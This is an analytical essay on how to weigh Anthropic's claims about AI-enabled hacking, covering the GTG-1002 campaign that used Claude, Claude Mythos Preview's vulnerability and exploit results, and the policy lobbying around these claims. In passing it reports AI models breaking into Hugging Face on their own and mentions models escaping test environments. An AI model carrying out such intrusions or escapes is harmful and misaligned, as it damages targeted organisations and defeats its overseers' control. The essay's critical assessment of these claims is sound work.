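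A reader can start with evidence that people outside the company can examine, such as logs, file signatures and vulnerability records. Figures such as "80 per cent" and "thousands" mean little until the reader knows 80 per cent of what, and thousands out of how many. The reader can then ask whether an older tool or a cheaper model would have done the same job, since a warning about a new model is only news if the model creates a new danger. Independent replication needs testers who design their own tests and whom the company cannot overrule. Some evidence emerges only later, sometimes after months, as victims come forward, software maintainers fix or reject the reported bugs, and the company corrects its figures.

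### The espionage campaign

In November 2025 Anthropic accused a Chinese group, which it labelled GTG-1002, of cyber espionage, but it gave the public almost no raw evidence to examine. Anthropic described the attackers' tools as standard open-source security software, but The Stack noted that it named none of them. *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* explains that, because the report lacked indicators of compromise, other organisations could not use it to tell whether the same group had attacked them. Such details can be supplied. Five weeks before Anthropic's report, Volexity, a security firm, published indicators with its own account of a China-linked group that used language models, and admitted that no single piece of evidence could prove the models' involvement.

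Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, responded to the complaint in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work*, saying that Anthropic had shared the indicators with technology firms, research laboratories and others with which it has information-sharing agreements, but did not want to release them to the general public. Outright invention is therefore unlikely, because any of the recipients could have exposed it. But sharing the indicators privately does not help a small bank that has no such agreement.

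The counts of targets and successes are clearer. In press coverage reproduced by the AI Incident Database, Klein put the "handful" of intrusions at no more than four, so the attackers got into at most about 13 per cent of their roughly 30 targets. The worst exaggerations of these counts came from outside Anthropic, whose wording did not justify them. CyberScoop reported in its opening sentence that the attackers had breached at least 30 organisations, and MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attack techniques that many security teams use, describes operations up to and including data theft at approximately 30 organisations.

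Anthropic's figure of 80 to 90 per cent for Claude's share of the work is harder to interpret. Anthropic inferred it from the volume and tempo of requests, and applied it to "tactical" work without defining a unit of work. In its example of one exploitation sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and the human operator for two to ten minutes, so the human did between about 1 and 14 per cent of the work by time. Counting decisions gives nearly the opposite result, because Anthropic estimated that each hacking campaign had perhaps four to six critical decision points, and people made those decisions. Neither measure includes the time people spent building the software framework that fed Claude its tasks, which Klein called the hardest part of the system. The estimate may well be right for the quantity Anthropic had in mind, but it does not mean that the attack ran without human direction.

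Klein was more restrained than Anthropic's announcement, which described a large-scale attack "executed without substantial human intervention". He told CyberScoop that it was "not fully automatic or fully agentic", but thought the same work would otherwise have taken a team of about ten. If he is right about how much AI can multiply one operator's work, that would be worrying even if the attack was not fully autonomous.

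Anthropic also admitted that it could see only what the attackers did through Claude. If they did any work by hand or with other software, Claude's true share was lower than Anthropic estimated. Anthropic nonetheless wrote that the case "likely reflects consistent patterns of behavior across frontier AI models", which it could not have known from its own logs.

Anthropic has corrected one figure. Its summary for general readers first gave the speed of the attack as "thousands of requests per second". A day later Anthropic changed this to "thousands of requests, often multiple per second", which is at least hundreds of times slower, and noted the change at the foot of the page. The error made the attack sound more alarming, but the quick and visible correction suggests carelessness more than intent.

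Several researchers doubted that the campaign was new. Kevin Beaumont, a British security researcher, wrote that the techniques were all off-the-shelf and that existing defences already detect them. *Security researchers question whether coding agents allow unprecedented automated attacks* summarises the views of other researchers, who thought that AI agents could not yet carry out multi-step tasks without human input and were little better at automating attacks than hacking tools that have existed for decades. Anthropic had already conceded that the attackers' own development work went into connecting common tools, but it wrote that the danger lay in how easily a model could coordinate them. Testing that claim would require comparing the campaign with one that used the same tools without a model. Jen Easterly, a former director of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency,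 credited Anthropic for disclosing the attack but pointed out that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had accelerated or how often people had to step in.

General doubts about what agents can do are now harder to defend. CyberScoop noted at the time that researchers at New York University had already automated large parts of a ransomware attack with a public version of ChatGPT. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face on their own. But later proof that such an attack is possible doesn't show that this one happened as Anthropic described it.

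Official bodies have mostly repeated the report. Leaders of the House Committee on Homeland Security relied on Anthropic's findings in *Homeland Republicans Request Anthropic, Google, Quantum Xchange Testimony* (2025), though they more cautiously called the operation "partially autonomous". Logan Graham, who heads the Anthropic team that tests its models for dangerous abilities, repeated the estimate of 80 to 90 per cent when he testified in December, according to IAPP's *US House subcommittees explore cybersecurity implications of AI, quantum computing*. MITRE's entry follows Anthropic's account step by step and cites one source for nearly every detail. SC Media had suggested that confirmation would come from victims or government agencies and might take time. A year later, the public evidence still appears to come from Anthropic.

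The least doubtful claim is that some group used Claude in real intrusions, since the firms that received the indicators have had a year to object. It remains uncertain how the work was divided between Claude and its operators, and who the operators were. Klein attributed the campaign to the Chinese state because the group's infrastructure, behaviour and targets resembled those of known Chinese groups. He also cited smaller clues, such as the group keeping office hours and pausing during a Chinese holiday, and said that he could not reveal everything. China's foreign ministry replied that the country does not support hacking. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, thought it odd that Chinese state hackers would choose an American model whose owner was likely to catch them, and guessed that they wanted to be seen. None of them has given the public a way to determine who the operators were.

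### Claude Mythos Preview

Outsiders had more to test in April 2026, when Anthropic announced a model called Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic withheld it from general release and gave it to selected organisations, about 50 by May, under a programme named Project Glasswing. The organisations were to find and repair flaws in important software before anyone else had a comparable model. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) quotes Anthropic's claim at launch that it had already identified "thousands of additional high- and critical-severity vulnerabilities". A vulnerability is a flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working method of using it.

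Readers could not check the number at launch. The system card was 244 pages long, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, a hostile review by flyingpenguin, found that the card's cybersecurity section gave no count of previously unknown vulnerabilities, no breakdown by severity and no rate of false positives (reported flaws that turn out not to be real). The "thousands" appeared only in the launch posts. In April, VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, searched the public register of vulnerabilities, which are listed by CVE identifier. It found 40 entries that credited Anthropic's researchers and only one that explicitly credited Glasswing.

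Some of the delay was unavoidable. By convention, researchers who discover a vulnerability keep it private for up to 90 days so that the software's maintainers can fix it before attackers learn of it. Anthropic responded by publishing a hash of each finding it had reported or planned to report. A hash is a short string computed from a document, and changing even one character of the document produces a different string. Once Anthropic publishes the details of a finding, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that the company hasn't changed those details since it published the hash. But the hash doesn't show that the flaw is real or when Anthropic found it, because the dates the company lists come from its own records and can be earlier than the hash.

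Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, objected that Anthropic had left out the false positives, any comparison with existing security tools, and the human labour behind the results. Without this information, readers can't tell whether the "thousands" of flaws were picked out from a far larger number of false positives, whether an established tool would have found the same flaws for less money, or whether skilled people did much of the work credited to the model.

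As a measure of quality, Anthropic reported that its contractors had reviewed 198 of the model's reports by hand and agreed with the model's severity rating in 89 per cent of them. Bruce Schneier, a well-known security writer, thought this incomplete because it did not show how many false alarms the model had raised before anyone selected reports for review.

Later figures suggest that the 198 reports were also unrepresentative. Anthropic's 22 May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), covers 1,752 findings in open-source software that the model had rated high or critical and that people, nearly all of them at outside security firms, had since assessed. The reviewers confirmed 1,587 (90.6 per cent) as real, but only 1,094 as high or critical. They therefore kept just 69 per cent of the real flaws in the top two grades, and exact agreement on severity cannot have been higher than that. The gap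 is wider when maintainers do the rating. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) examines findings that both Claude and a maintainer had graded. Claude rated 91.5 per cent of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that severely. Maintainers may prefer to play down flaws in their own software, but the firms Anthropic had engaged also gave many findings lower ratings than the model did.

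### Cheaper models and outside tests

Critics also pointed to small open-weight models. Soon after the launch, AISLE, a security company, reported that such models could find flaws that Anthropic had showcased. But AISLE had first isolated the relevant code, which removed most of the search. Recognising a flaw in a function supplied by the tester is easier than finding that function in a large program. A model that passes the easier test may also flag sound code, which testers will notice only if they include some. The result does show that recognising these flaws does not require a frontier model.

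Schneier, in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, went further in June and denied that Mythos finds vulnerabilities better than other models do. Anthropic had partly conceded this in its May update, which acknowledged that many generally available models can already find large numbers of vulnerabilities, though not the most sophisticated ones. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*, wrote that Anthropic was most worried in its internal tests by the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and join them into complete attacks. Evidence about finding flaws doesn't bear directly on that ability.

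Several of Glasswing's partners compared Mythos Preview with what they had before. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser while testing the model, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. The count is more reliable than most because Mozilla's own engineers made the repairs, though some of the increase may be due to more time and computing spent on the later search. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* adds that Mozilla considered the model as good as elite security researchers but saw no entirely new classes of flaw. Palo Alto Networks, a security company, reported that AI had done a year's worth of penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a system) in under three weeks. It credited frontier models generally, including OpenAI's, which supports Anthropic's account of a large gain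 in capability but weakens the claim that Mythos stood alone.

The UK government's AI Security Institute ran the most informative outside test. It built a simulated corporate network in which a complete attack takes 32 steps. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts, and in 6 of 10 in a later round. With so few attempts, chance alone would produce a gap that large more than a third of the time, so the rise is weak evidence of improvement. The comparison with earlier models is stronger evidence, because none of them had finished the simulation. OODA Loop's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reprints the institute's judgement that the model was "a step up over previous frontier models" in a field that was already improving rapidly.

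This partly answers Khlaaf's point about human labour, because no expert steered the model between steps. It also bears on the ability that Cheng and colleagues said worried them most. But the simulated network had no active defenders, so the result cannot show that Mythos could break into a well-guarded company. Mythos also did well on other tests. XBOW, which makes automated tools for finding security flaws, called it a "significant step up over all existing models" on its own test of web exploits. Mythos also ranked first on two academic benchmarks, though Anthropic had supported the development of both.

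### Reported, checked and patched

The public argument has mostly been about how many flaws Glasswing found, and the two sides often quote numbers from different stages of the process. Anthropic (2026) keeps running totals for open-source software on a public dashboard. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026), a May post to a security mailing list, reproduces part of the dashboard's first version. The table combines the dashboard totals with those in Anthropic's May update.

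| Findings in open-source software | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reported by the models, before any check | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Checked by people | 1,752 (only those the model rated high or critical) | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 (same group) | 6,009 |
| Sent to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Sent to maintainers without an independent check | 1,129 | 3,225 |
| Patched, as far as Anthropic knows | 97 | 629 |

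The top row counts candidates, so quoting it as a number of vulnerabilities would be wrong. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines candidates as all the distinct crashes and hypotheses that Claude produced, before anyone sorted them. The November totals combine findings from Mythos Preview and other Claude models.

Anthropic calculates from the middle rows that 94.2 per cent of reviewed findings are real. But the reviewers had examined only about 17 per cent of the candidates, and Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. The definition of "real" is also generous, because it includes flaws that someone else had already reported and flaws that a maintainer will probably never fix because attackers could not normally reach the code. Anthropic explains all this on the dashboard and calls the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact.

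By that measure the programme looks much smaller. By November, maintainers had patched about 12 per cent of what Anthropic had sent them. In May the company gave three reasons why so few flaws had been patched: the 90-day period had only just begun, Anthropic was probably missing some patches, and maintainers were overloaded. The 90 days have since passed for the early reports. Even if all 629 patches were for the 1,596 flaws that Anthropic had reported by 22 May, they would cover only about 39 per cent of them. The true share could be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found that many of its reports were duplicates and lowered three of its totals in November.

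The lack of a patch is weak evidence that a reported flaw isn't real. Volunteers maintain much open-source software, and some of them asked Anthropic to slow down its flaw reports. Anthropic says a serious flaw takes two weeks to patch on average, but that figure presumably excludes flaws that nobody has patched yet, so we can't use it to predict how long those will take.

Patrick Garrity, the VulnCheck researcher who has audited Glasswing since April, is much harsher, and his numbers need the same checks. In November he reported that only 217 of the findings were fixed and wrote that this looked to him like "a staggering failure". *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) publicised the figure. The 217 figure comes from Anthropic's itemised ledger, but the dashboard reports 629 patches. Garrity had noticed a similar mismatch in September,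 when the ledger listed 202 fixes and the dashboard showed 421, and he suspected that nobody was reviewing the records properly. His complaint about the bookkeeping is fair, but it is also a reason not to assume the lower number is correct. He had also traced 442 CVEs to Anthropic by other means, about twice the number of fixes in the ledger, although a flaw can receive a CVE before it is patched.

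He also found that attackers had exploited only 2 of those 442, and concluded that Anthropic had oversold the danger. This doesn't follow. Glasswing was meant to get flaws repaired before attackers could use them, so one would expect a low number whether the programme worked or the flaws were of no use to attackers.

His evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, is better. Curl's maintainers judged three of Mythos's five findings to be false positives, one an ordinary bug and one a vulnerability. In October Anthropic launched OSS Scanner, a service that leaves more of the checking to the maintainers who sign up for it. By November curl had published 34 reports from the service. Its maintainers had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities and confirmed six as vulnerabilities of low severity, with nine still to assess. Curl is one carefully tested program and cannot represent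 the 680 projects to which Anthropic has sent reports, but these acceptance rates are far below 94 per cent, and maintainers elsewhere may be finding the same.

Anthropic's claim of thousands of real vulnerabilities has proved correct, since reviewers had confirmed about 6,000 by November. But its claim that thousands were of high or critical severity went beyond the evidence at the time. Six weeks later, people had confirmed 1,094 such vulnerabilities in open-source software. Anthropic forecast nearly 3,900 by assuming that the unreviewed findings were as reliable as the reviewed ones. It has not itemised the counts behind its partners' total of more than ten thousand, so Schneier's complaint that the company was in effect asking readers to trust it still applies to much of the total.

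Anthropic has answered Khlaaf on false positives for the findings that reviewers have checked, but not for the other 31,600 or so. The dashboard doesn't report how many hours Anthropic's staff and the outside firms spent, and the partners' before-and-after accounts cannot replace a controlled comparison with existing tools. One can still dispute whether Mythos was much better than its rivals at finding flaws, but it is much harder to dispute that it could carry out a long attack on a poorly defended network, because the UK institute watched it do so.

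## Find out what the company asks of regulators and what it would gain

Much of what Anthropic reported about Mythos Preview has held up, but an accurate warning can still help a company obtain rules that suit it. To find out whether it does, a critic has to identify a particular clause the company wants, not just say that it wants regulation. The critic can then work out who would have to obey the clause, who already complies, and who couldn't comply.

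In June, two months after it announced the model, Anthropic (2026) published a framework that asked for rules on companies that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, provided that their annual revenue from AI exceeds $500 million or their annual AI research budget exceeds $1 billion. These companies would have to test their models for four dangers, including offensive hacking. They would also have to publish a system card with each significantly more capable model and a risk report at least every six months, report serious incidents to a government agency within 15 days, and let an independent evaluator examine their best models. Anthropic also wanted the government to be able to block dangerous models, and listed several ways to do this without choosing one.

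Anthropic could easily comply with some of this because it already publishes system cards. A rival that publishes less would have to change more, which is the advantage the former congressional staffer described to Wei and colleagues. Other parts could hurt Anthropic, since evaluators could publish their disagreements with its risk reports, fines would grow with its worldwide revenue, and the government might block its next model. A large developer that discloses little about its tests might still lose more than Anthropic overall, but a small start-up wouldn't, because the framework exempts it.

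Anthropic has also eased its proposal for small companies. Its July 2025 version put the revenue cutoff at about $100 million, according to PPC Land's *Anthropic proposes new transparency framework for frontier AI models* (2025). Anthropic has since raised the cutoff fivefold, which suggests that it isn't trying to burden smaller rivals, though it may simply have copied the figure in SB 53. Cesar Fernandez, who handles Anthropic's relations with state and local governments, told WIRED (2026) that it was "hard to imagine a startup meeting that threshold". WIRED replied that Safe Superintelligence, Thinking Machines Lab and Mistral have each raised billions of dollars and might meet it before long. They could do so sooner than Fernandez's remark suggests, because the June framework would cover even a company with no revenue if it spent $1 billion a year on research.

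### Where a company's requests leave a record

The Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995 requires companies that lobby the federal government to file regular reports naming their lobbyists, the subjects discussed and the money spent. One report from the end of 2024, described in cainhillier's *Feeling the Elephant*, shows that Microsoft paid a lobbying firm $60,000 to discuss artificial intelligence, cloud computing, supply chains, privacy, government surveillance and the liability of websites. It doesn't show which subject took up most of the time or which members of Congress the lobbyists met. Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out that listing a bill also doesn't show whether the company supported or opposed it.

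In the second quarter of 2026, Meta spent $5.99 million on federal lobbying, Google $3.57 million, Anthropic nearly $2 million and OpenAI $1.2 million, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Anthropic spent more in the first half of the year than in all of 2025. Anthropic and OpenAI each set another record in the third quarter, spending $2.11 million and $1.53 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) reports slightly more for the chipmaker Nvidia, $2.15 million, but Nvidia uses a different accounting method, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Fortune (2026) counted 307 lobbyists working for these five companies and Microsoft in the first quarter, more than one for every two members of Congress.

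The totals are weak evidence of motive, but the subjects listed in the filings can suggest where to look. OpenAI's third-quarter filing lists cybersecurity evaluations of its most advanced models and antitrust protection for competitors that share information. Such protection would let developers warn each other about attacks without fear of prosecution. It might also let them coordinate in ways that harm customers, so a critic should read the proposed wording.

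Bill endorsements and submissions to government agencies are more useful, because they require the company to take a position. In March 2025, for example, OpenAI proposed to the White House that developers get relief from state AI laws in return for cooperating with the federal government.

Political donations also show which side a company is on. Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Pledges $20 Million to Candidates Who Favor AI Safety* (2026) reported Anthropic's February gift to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who want more AI regulation. The group has since raised a total of $80 million, half of it from Anthropic, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. The group's main opponent, Leading the Future, planned to spend $125 million in 2026 on candidates who prefer lighter regulation. Its donors include the venture capitalists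 Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*, report that Brockman and his wife gave $50 million over the election cycle, mostly to Republican campaigns. Brockman gave his own money, so his donations don't establish OpenAI's position. Meta set up its own political groups with $65 million and later withdrew $25 million, according to a journalist's post quoted by thezvi in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*.

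These sums are a better measure of effort than of influence. A group financed mainly by Leading the Future spent over $8 million against Alex Bores, the lead sponsor of New York's AI safety law, and he lost his race for Congress. But most of the competitive candidates Leading the Future backed lost in November, according to Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’*.

Anthropic's $40 million is good evidence that it wants regulation and isn't just using the subject to advertise. It doesn't show why, since a sincere company and a self-interested one might both pay for friendly legislators. WIRED adds that no frontier developer has campaigned as hard for state laws on jobs, data centres or children's use of chatbots. Fernandez answered that Anthropic was already discussing these issues with legislators. The weaker campaigning fits the distraction explanation, but a company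 that sincerely thought catastrophic risks mattered more would also spend its money this way.

### What the laws would do

Anthropic has sometimes opposed the federal government's plans and sometimes asked it to do more. In 2025 it irritated White House officials by lobbying Congress to vote against preemption, a block on state AI rules (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump’s big bill*). Two members of the House, Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan, revived preemption in a June 2026 draft (Broadband Breakfast, 2026, *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*). The draft borrows independent audits from Illinois's SB 315. IAPP's *A view from DC* calls these audits the Illinois bill's main distinguishing feature.

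| Law or bill | Developers' positions | Who is covered | Effect on open-weight models |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (the governor vetoed it in 2024) | OpenAI, Meta and Google opposed it; Anthropic asked for changes, then wrote that the benefits probably outweighed the costs | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | No ban, but developers had some responsibility for modified copies |
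| California SB 53 (2025) | Anthropic supported it; OpenAI said it could live with it | Models above 10²⁶ operations; heavier duties above $500 million in revenue | Same publishing and reporting duties as for closed models |
| New York RAISE Act (2025) | Anthropic supported it; a group part-funded by OpenAI's president campaigned against its sponsor | Large frontier developers; the final version follows California's $500 million threshold | An earlier text prohibited the release of "high-risk models"; the final one is closer to SB 53 |
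| Illinois SB 315 (2026) | Anthropic was by then asking states to go beyond self-reporting | Frontier developers, in a law similar to California's and New York's | Adds independent audits, which an open developer would also have to pay for |
| Federal block on state AI laws (2025 proposal) | Anthropic lobbied against it; OpenAI wanted relief from state laws | The states, so no company threshold | Would have removed state duties from open and closed developers |
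| Obernolte–Trahan draft (June 2026) | Anthropic accepted preemption only alongside a strong federal law | Developers of the most powerful models with more than $500 million in revenue | No ban; audits every six months |
| Controls on chip exports to China | Anthropic wants them tighter; Nvidia has argued for looser ones | Sellers of advanced chips, with thresholds based on chip performance | None directly, but they slow Chinese laboratories that publish their models |

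The earlier text of the RAISE Act, summarised in *November 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Tolentino and Lennett, 2025), would have been hardest on open developers. A closed developer might have made a high-risk model safe enough to sell by adding filters and monitoring its customers, but an open developer can do neither after it publishes the weights.

A developer can gain more from preemption than relief from state safety rules. The June draft would have replaced California's frontier safety law with federal duties, some of them stricter. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft would also have displaced AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. A company facing lawsuits over its training data might accept frequent audits to end that requirement. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should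 Do Something*, considered the draft the best federal framework for frontier AI yet proposed, but thought its preemption was so broad that the draft would do more harm than good as written.

### Does Anthropic want to outlaw open-weight models?

At the VivaTech conference in Paris, LeCun said that companies like Anthropic were "basically lobbying to essentially make open source illegal" (French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled*). This accusation is more specific than a charge of "regulatory capture", so evidence can count against it.

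The claim became urgent in July 2026, when the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 nearly matched the best American models at a fraction of their cost. The Trump administration considered restricting Chinese models. On 24 July, Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and others published a letter, Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. OpenAI and Google also signed, leaving Anthropic as the most prominent company that hadn't, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026). Some people accused Anthropic of wanting a ban to protect its business.

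Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called models without dangerous capabilities a public good, and argued that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals from using them. He wrote that such a ban would protect American AI companies from competition, but that this had never been his goal.

The public record mostly supports his denial. None of the laws in the table bans open weights, and Fernandez told WIRED that no state bill Anthropic has endorsed singles them out. OpenAI came closer to asking for a ban when it suggested, in its March 2025 submission, that allied countries prohibit Chinese-made models that threaten privacy and security. LeCun could still be right about private lobbying, which the filings wouldn't reveal, but he would need a document or a witness to show it.

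But LeCun said "essentially", and a rule can shut out open models without naming them. Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. The June framework would let the government act if a covered model poses a significant catastrophic risk "even taking active safeguards into account". Suppose an evaluator finds that an open model and a closed one could each guide an attack on a hospital's network. The closed model's developer can show that its filters block most such requests and that it suspends customers who keep trying. Anyone who downloads the open model can remove its filters without its developer knowing. The closed model might therefore pass and the open one fail, even though they have the same capability.

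Other duties fit open developers badly. The framework's possible remedies include an order to restrict access to a released model. A closed developer can switch the model off, but an open developer can't recall copies from other people's computers. The framework also requires developers to protect model weights from theft, which makes little sense once they have given the weights away. SB 53 avoids this problem by requiring developers to describe how they protect only the weights they haven't released. Anthropic could make the same exception, but the duties its framework proposes don't mention open weights.

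The rules would not apply to most open developers, because they are too small or their models are too weak. They would apply to a company with the resources of Meta or Nvidia if it wanted to publish a model near the frontier. They might not reach the Chinese laboratories, which American law can't easily compel to comply. Amodei concedes that testing would have to be global to be effective.

LeCun's claim therefore misdescribes what Anthropic has publicly asked for. Anthropic's proposals could, however, prevent large companies from publishing the weights of their most dangerous models. Amodei would probably not dispute this, since he thinks open models may carry more risk because nobody can monitor or withdraw them. Anthropic, like every closed developer, would gain commercially if the strongest open models disappeared. But the proposals also follow from Amodei's stated view of the danger,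 so we can't infer his motive from the proposals or from the commercial interest.

### Chips and copied models

Anthropic makes two other requests that would hurt Chinese competitors, and critics often treat them as part of a campaign against open weights. Both would apply to a Chinese company whether or not it published its models.

Anthropic wants the United States to stop selling powerful chips and chipmaking equipment to China and to act against smuggling. Amodei supports this mainly because he fears that an authoritarian government will build the strongest models and use them for military conquest or repression, which he points out it could do without releasing them. Tighter controls would also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, but they would help OpenAI, Google and Meta just as much, and Nvidia would lose sales.

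The other request concerns distillation, the common and often legitimate practice of training one model on another's outputs. WIRED reports that in June 2026 Anthropic wrote to the US government accusing the Chinese company Alibaba of distilling Claude by systematically prompting it. Some researchers dismissed the accusation as another form of regulatory capture, saying Anthropic wanted Chinese open models banned so that the American businesses that rely on them would have to buy from Anthropic.

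Anthropic has an obvious commercial interest here, since a distilled model competes with the original and costs much less to develop. But a company can want protection from copying without wanting to capture its regulators. Even the letter defending open weights says that unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models "raise legitimate concerns".

Whether a complaint about distillation would restrict the use of open models depends on the remedy. In the June framework, Anthropic asked for channels through which developers can report distillation to the government and to each other, which wouldn't affect anyone's right to use an open model. But the administration was considering sanctions against laboratories accused of distillation, and sanctions can make it illegal for Americans to do business with a company. A successful complaint could produce much of the ban that Amodei says he doesn't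 want. Critics should ask Anthropic whether American businesses ought to remain free to use models from a company it has accused of copying.

### When a developer asks for less

Developers also lobby to weaken or delay regulation, whereas LeCun and Sacks, in their accusations, assume that Anthropic wants strict rules. Amba Kak of the AI Now Institute told the Financial Times that the industry's recent lobbying was at least "as much about deterring regulation" as about winning government support, according to PYMNTS's *AI Companies Ramp Up Lobbying Efforts Amid Pressure in DC* (2026).

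Senators Ted Cruz, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, spent part of 2026 negotiating an AI safety bill. By 29 September the talks had stalled, and Cruz said a committee vote would have to wait until after the election (Everett and Gold (2026), *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). According to Newsquawk's *US Senators Thune (R), Cruz (R) and Klobuchar (D) were close to*, unnamed sources told the Washington outlet Punchbowl that disagreements with Anthropic had put a near-agreement on hold. Anthropic wanted the bill to require public disclosure of risks, but objected to giving the Commerce Department an ongoing power to obtain injunctions (court orders to stop doing something).

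If the report is right, Anthropic asked for more disclosure and less enforcement than the senators offered. That suits a company that already discloses a lot and would rather not have the government halt its models. It also suits a company that distrusts the current government, and Anthropic had a recent reason for distrust. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed export controls that forced it to end public access to its two most powerful models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The department withdrew the controls at the end of the month (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026, *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*).

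On 16 October, Politico reported that Anthropic had been showing members of Congress its own draft bill. Under the bill, the government could block a model only to prevent a foreseeable, imminent disaster that would cause more than $1 billion in damage or kill or severely injure more than 50 people. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal judge, and no other agency could halt a model independently. The bill would also override state rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports, according to Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI*.

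In June, Anthropic had written that Congress should override state law only by enacting a federal regime at least as strong as the strongest measures in its framework. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* compared that position with the company's draft bill. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi, a newsletter writer who wants stricter regulation, concluded that Anthropic's policy team had put business interests ahead of safety. He objected that the draft was weaker overall than the FRONTIER Act, a House bill from the summer. Charlie Bullock, quoted in the same piece, called the draft "pretty reasonable" and credited Anthropic with better terms for auditors. He agreed that it was much weaker on rulemaking and emergency shutdowns, but thought someone who took safety seriously might want that if they didn't trust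 the president to use those powers fairly.

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft was a basis for discussion and that Anthropic would revise its preemption clause. He said that the thresholds came from California law and that the bill would not replace the government's national security powers or export controls. He added that it would let a court halt a company's internal use of a model and would require a report whenever a model escaped its test environment and got into outside systems.

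The threshold matters when judging Anthropic's warnings about hacking. The law firm Baker Botts observes in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026) that no incident developers have disclosed so far has caused anything like $1 billion in damage. The thezvi newsletter infers that an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face wouldn't trigger the blocking power. That goes a little too far, because the draft concerns the damage a model might soon do, and a modest intrusion could be evidence of worse to come. Still, the government would find it hard to prove in court that a billion-dollar attack was imminent. If Anthropic used frightening reports to obtain this bill, it would be offering milder rules to forestall stricter ones, which is nearly the opposite of what Sacks accused it of. But the draft would create new federal duties, so a company that wanted no regulation would have had no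 reason to write it.

### What the accusers would gain

The same questions apply to the people making the accusations. When LeCun replied to Murphy, he still worked for Meta, which had open-weight models. He now has his own company, AMI Labs, which is trying to overtake the large language models that Anthropic sells, and he promotes Project Tapestry, an effort to build an open foundation model. Rules that burdened open developers could hurt both. But he argued inside Meta for releasing Llama 2 openly in 2023, long before he founded AMI Labs, so the company can't be the source of his opinion.

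The New York Times reported in November 2025 that Sacks had kept 708 technology investments, at least 449 of them in companies with ties to AI. His spokeswoman called the suggestion of a conflict of interest false. Some of those companies might well do better without state AI laws. He also worked for an administration that wanted to block such laws, and Anthropic had lobbied against blocking them.

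Altman's interest is simpler, because OpenAI competes with Anthropic for the same customers and investors. If banks and governments believed Mythos was uniquely good at hacking, they might buy from Anthropic instead. Altman gave them a reason not to by using the phrase "fear-based marketing".

Nvidia sells chips to anyone who trains or runs a model. Export controls reduce its sales in China, and it lobbied on them in the third quarter. Open models help Nvidia because thousands of companies can run them on their own hardware, much of which Nvidia makes. Its support for open weights therefore serves its business as much as Anthropic's caution about them serves Anthropic's.

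A speaker's stake in an issue matters when we have to take their word for something. Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that Anthropic privately wants a ban on open models. If LeCun would say so 90 per cent of the time when it was true and 60 per cent of the time when it was false, his accusation should raise the reader's estimate only to about 27 per cent. If he had nothing at stake and would say so only 10 per cent of the time when it was false, the estimate should rise to about 69 per cent. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why an accusation from someone with a stake is weaker evidence, though still evidence. Amodei's denial is weaker evidence for the same reason.

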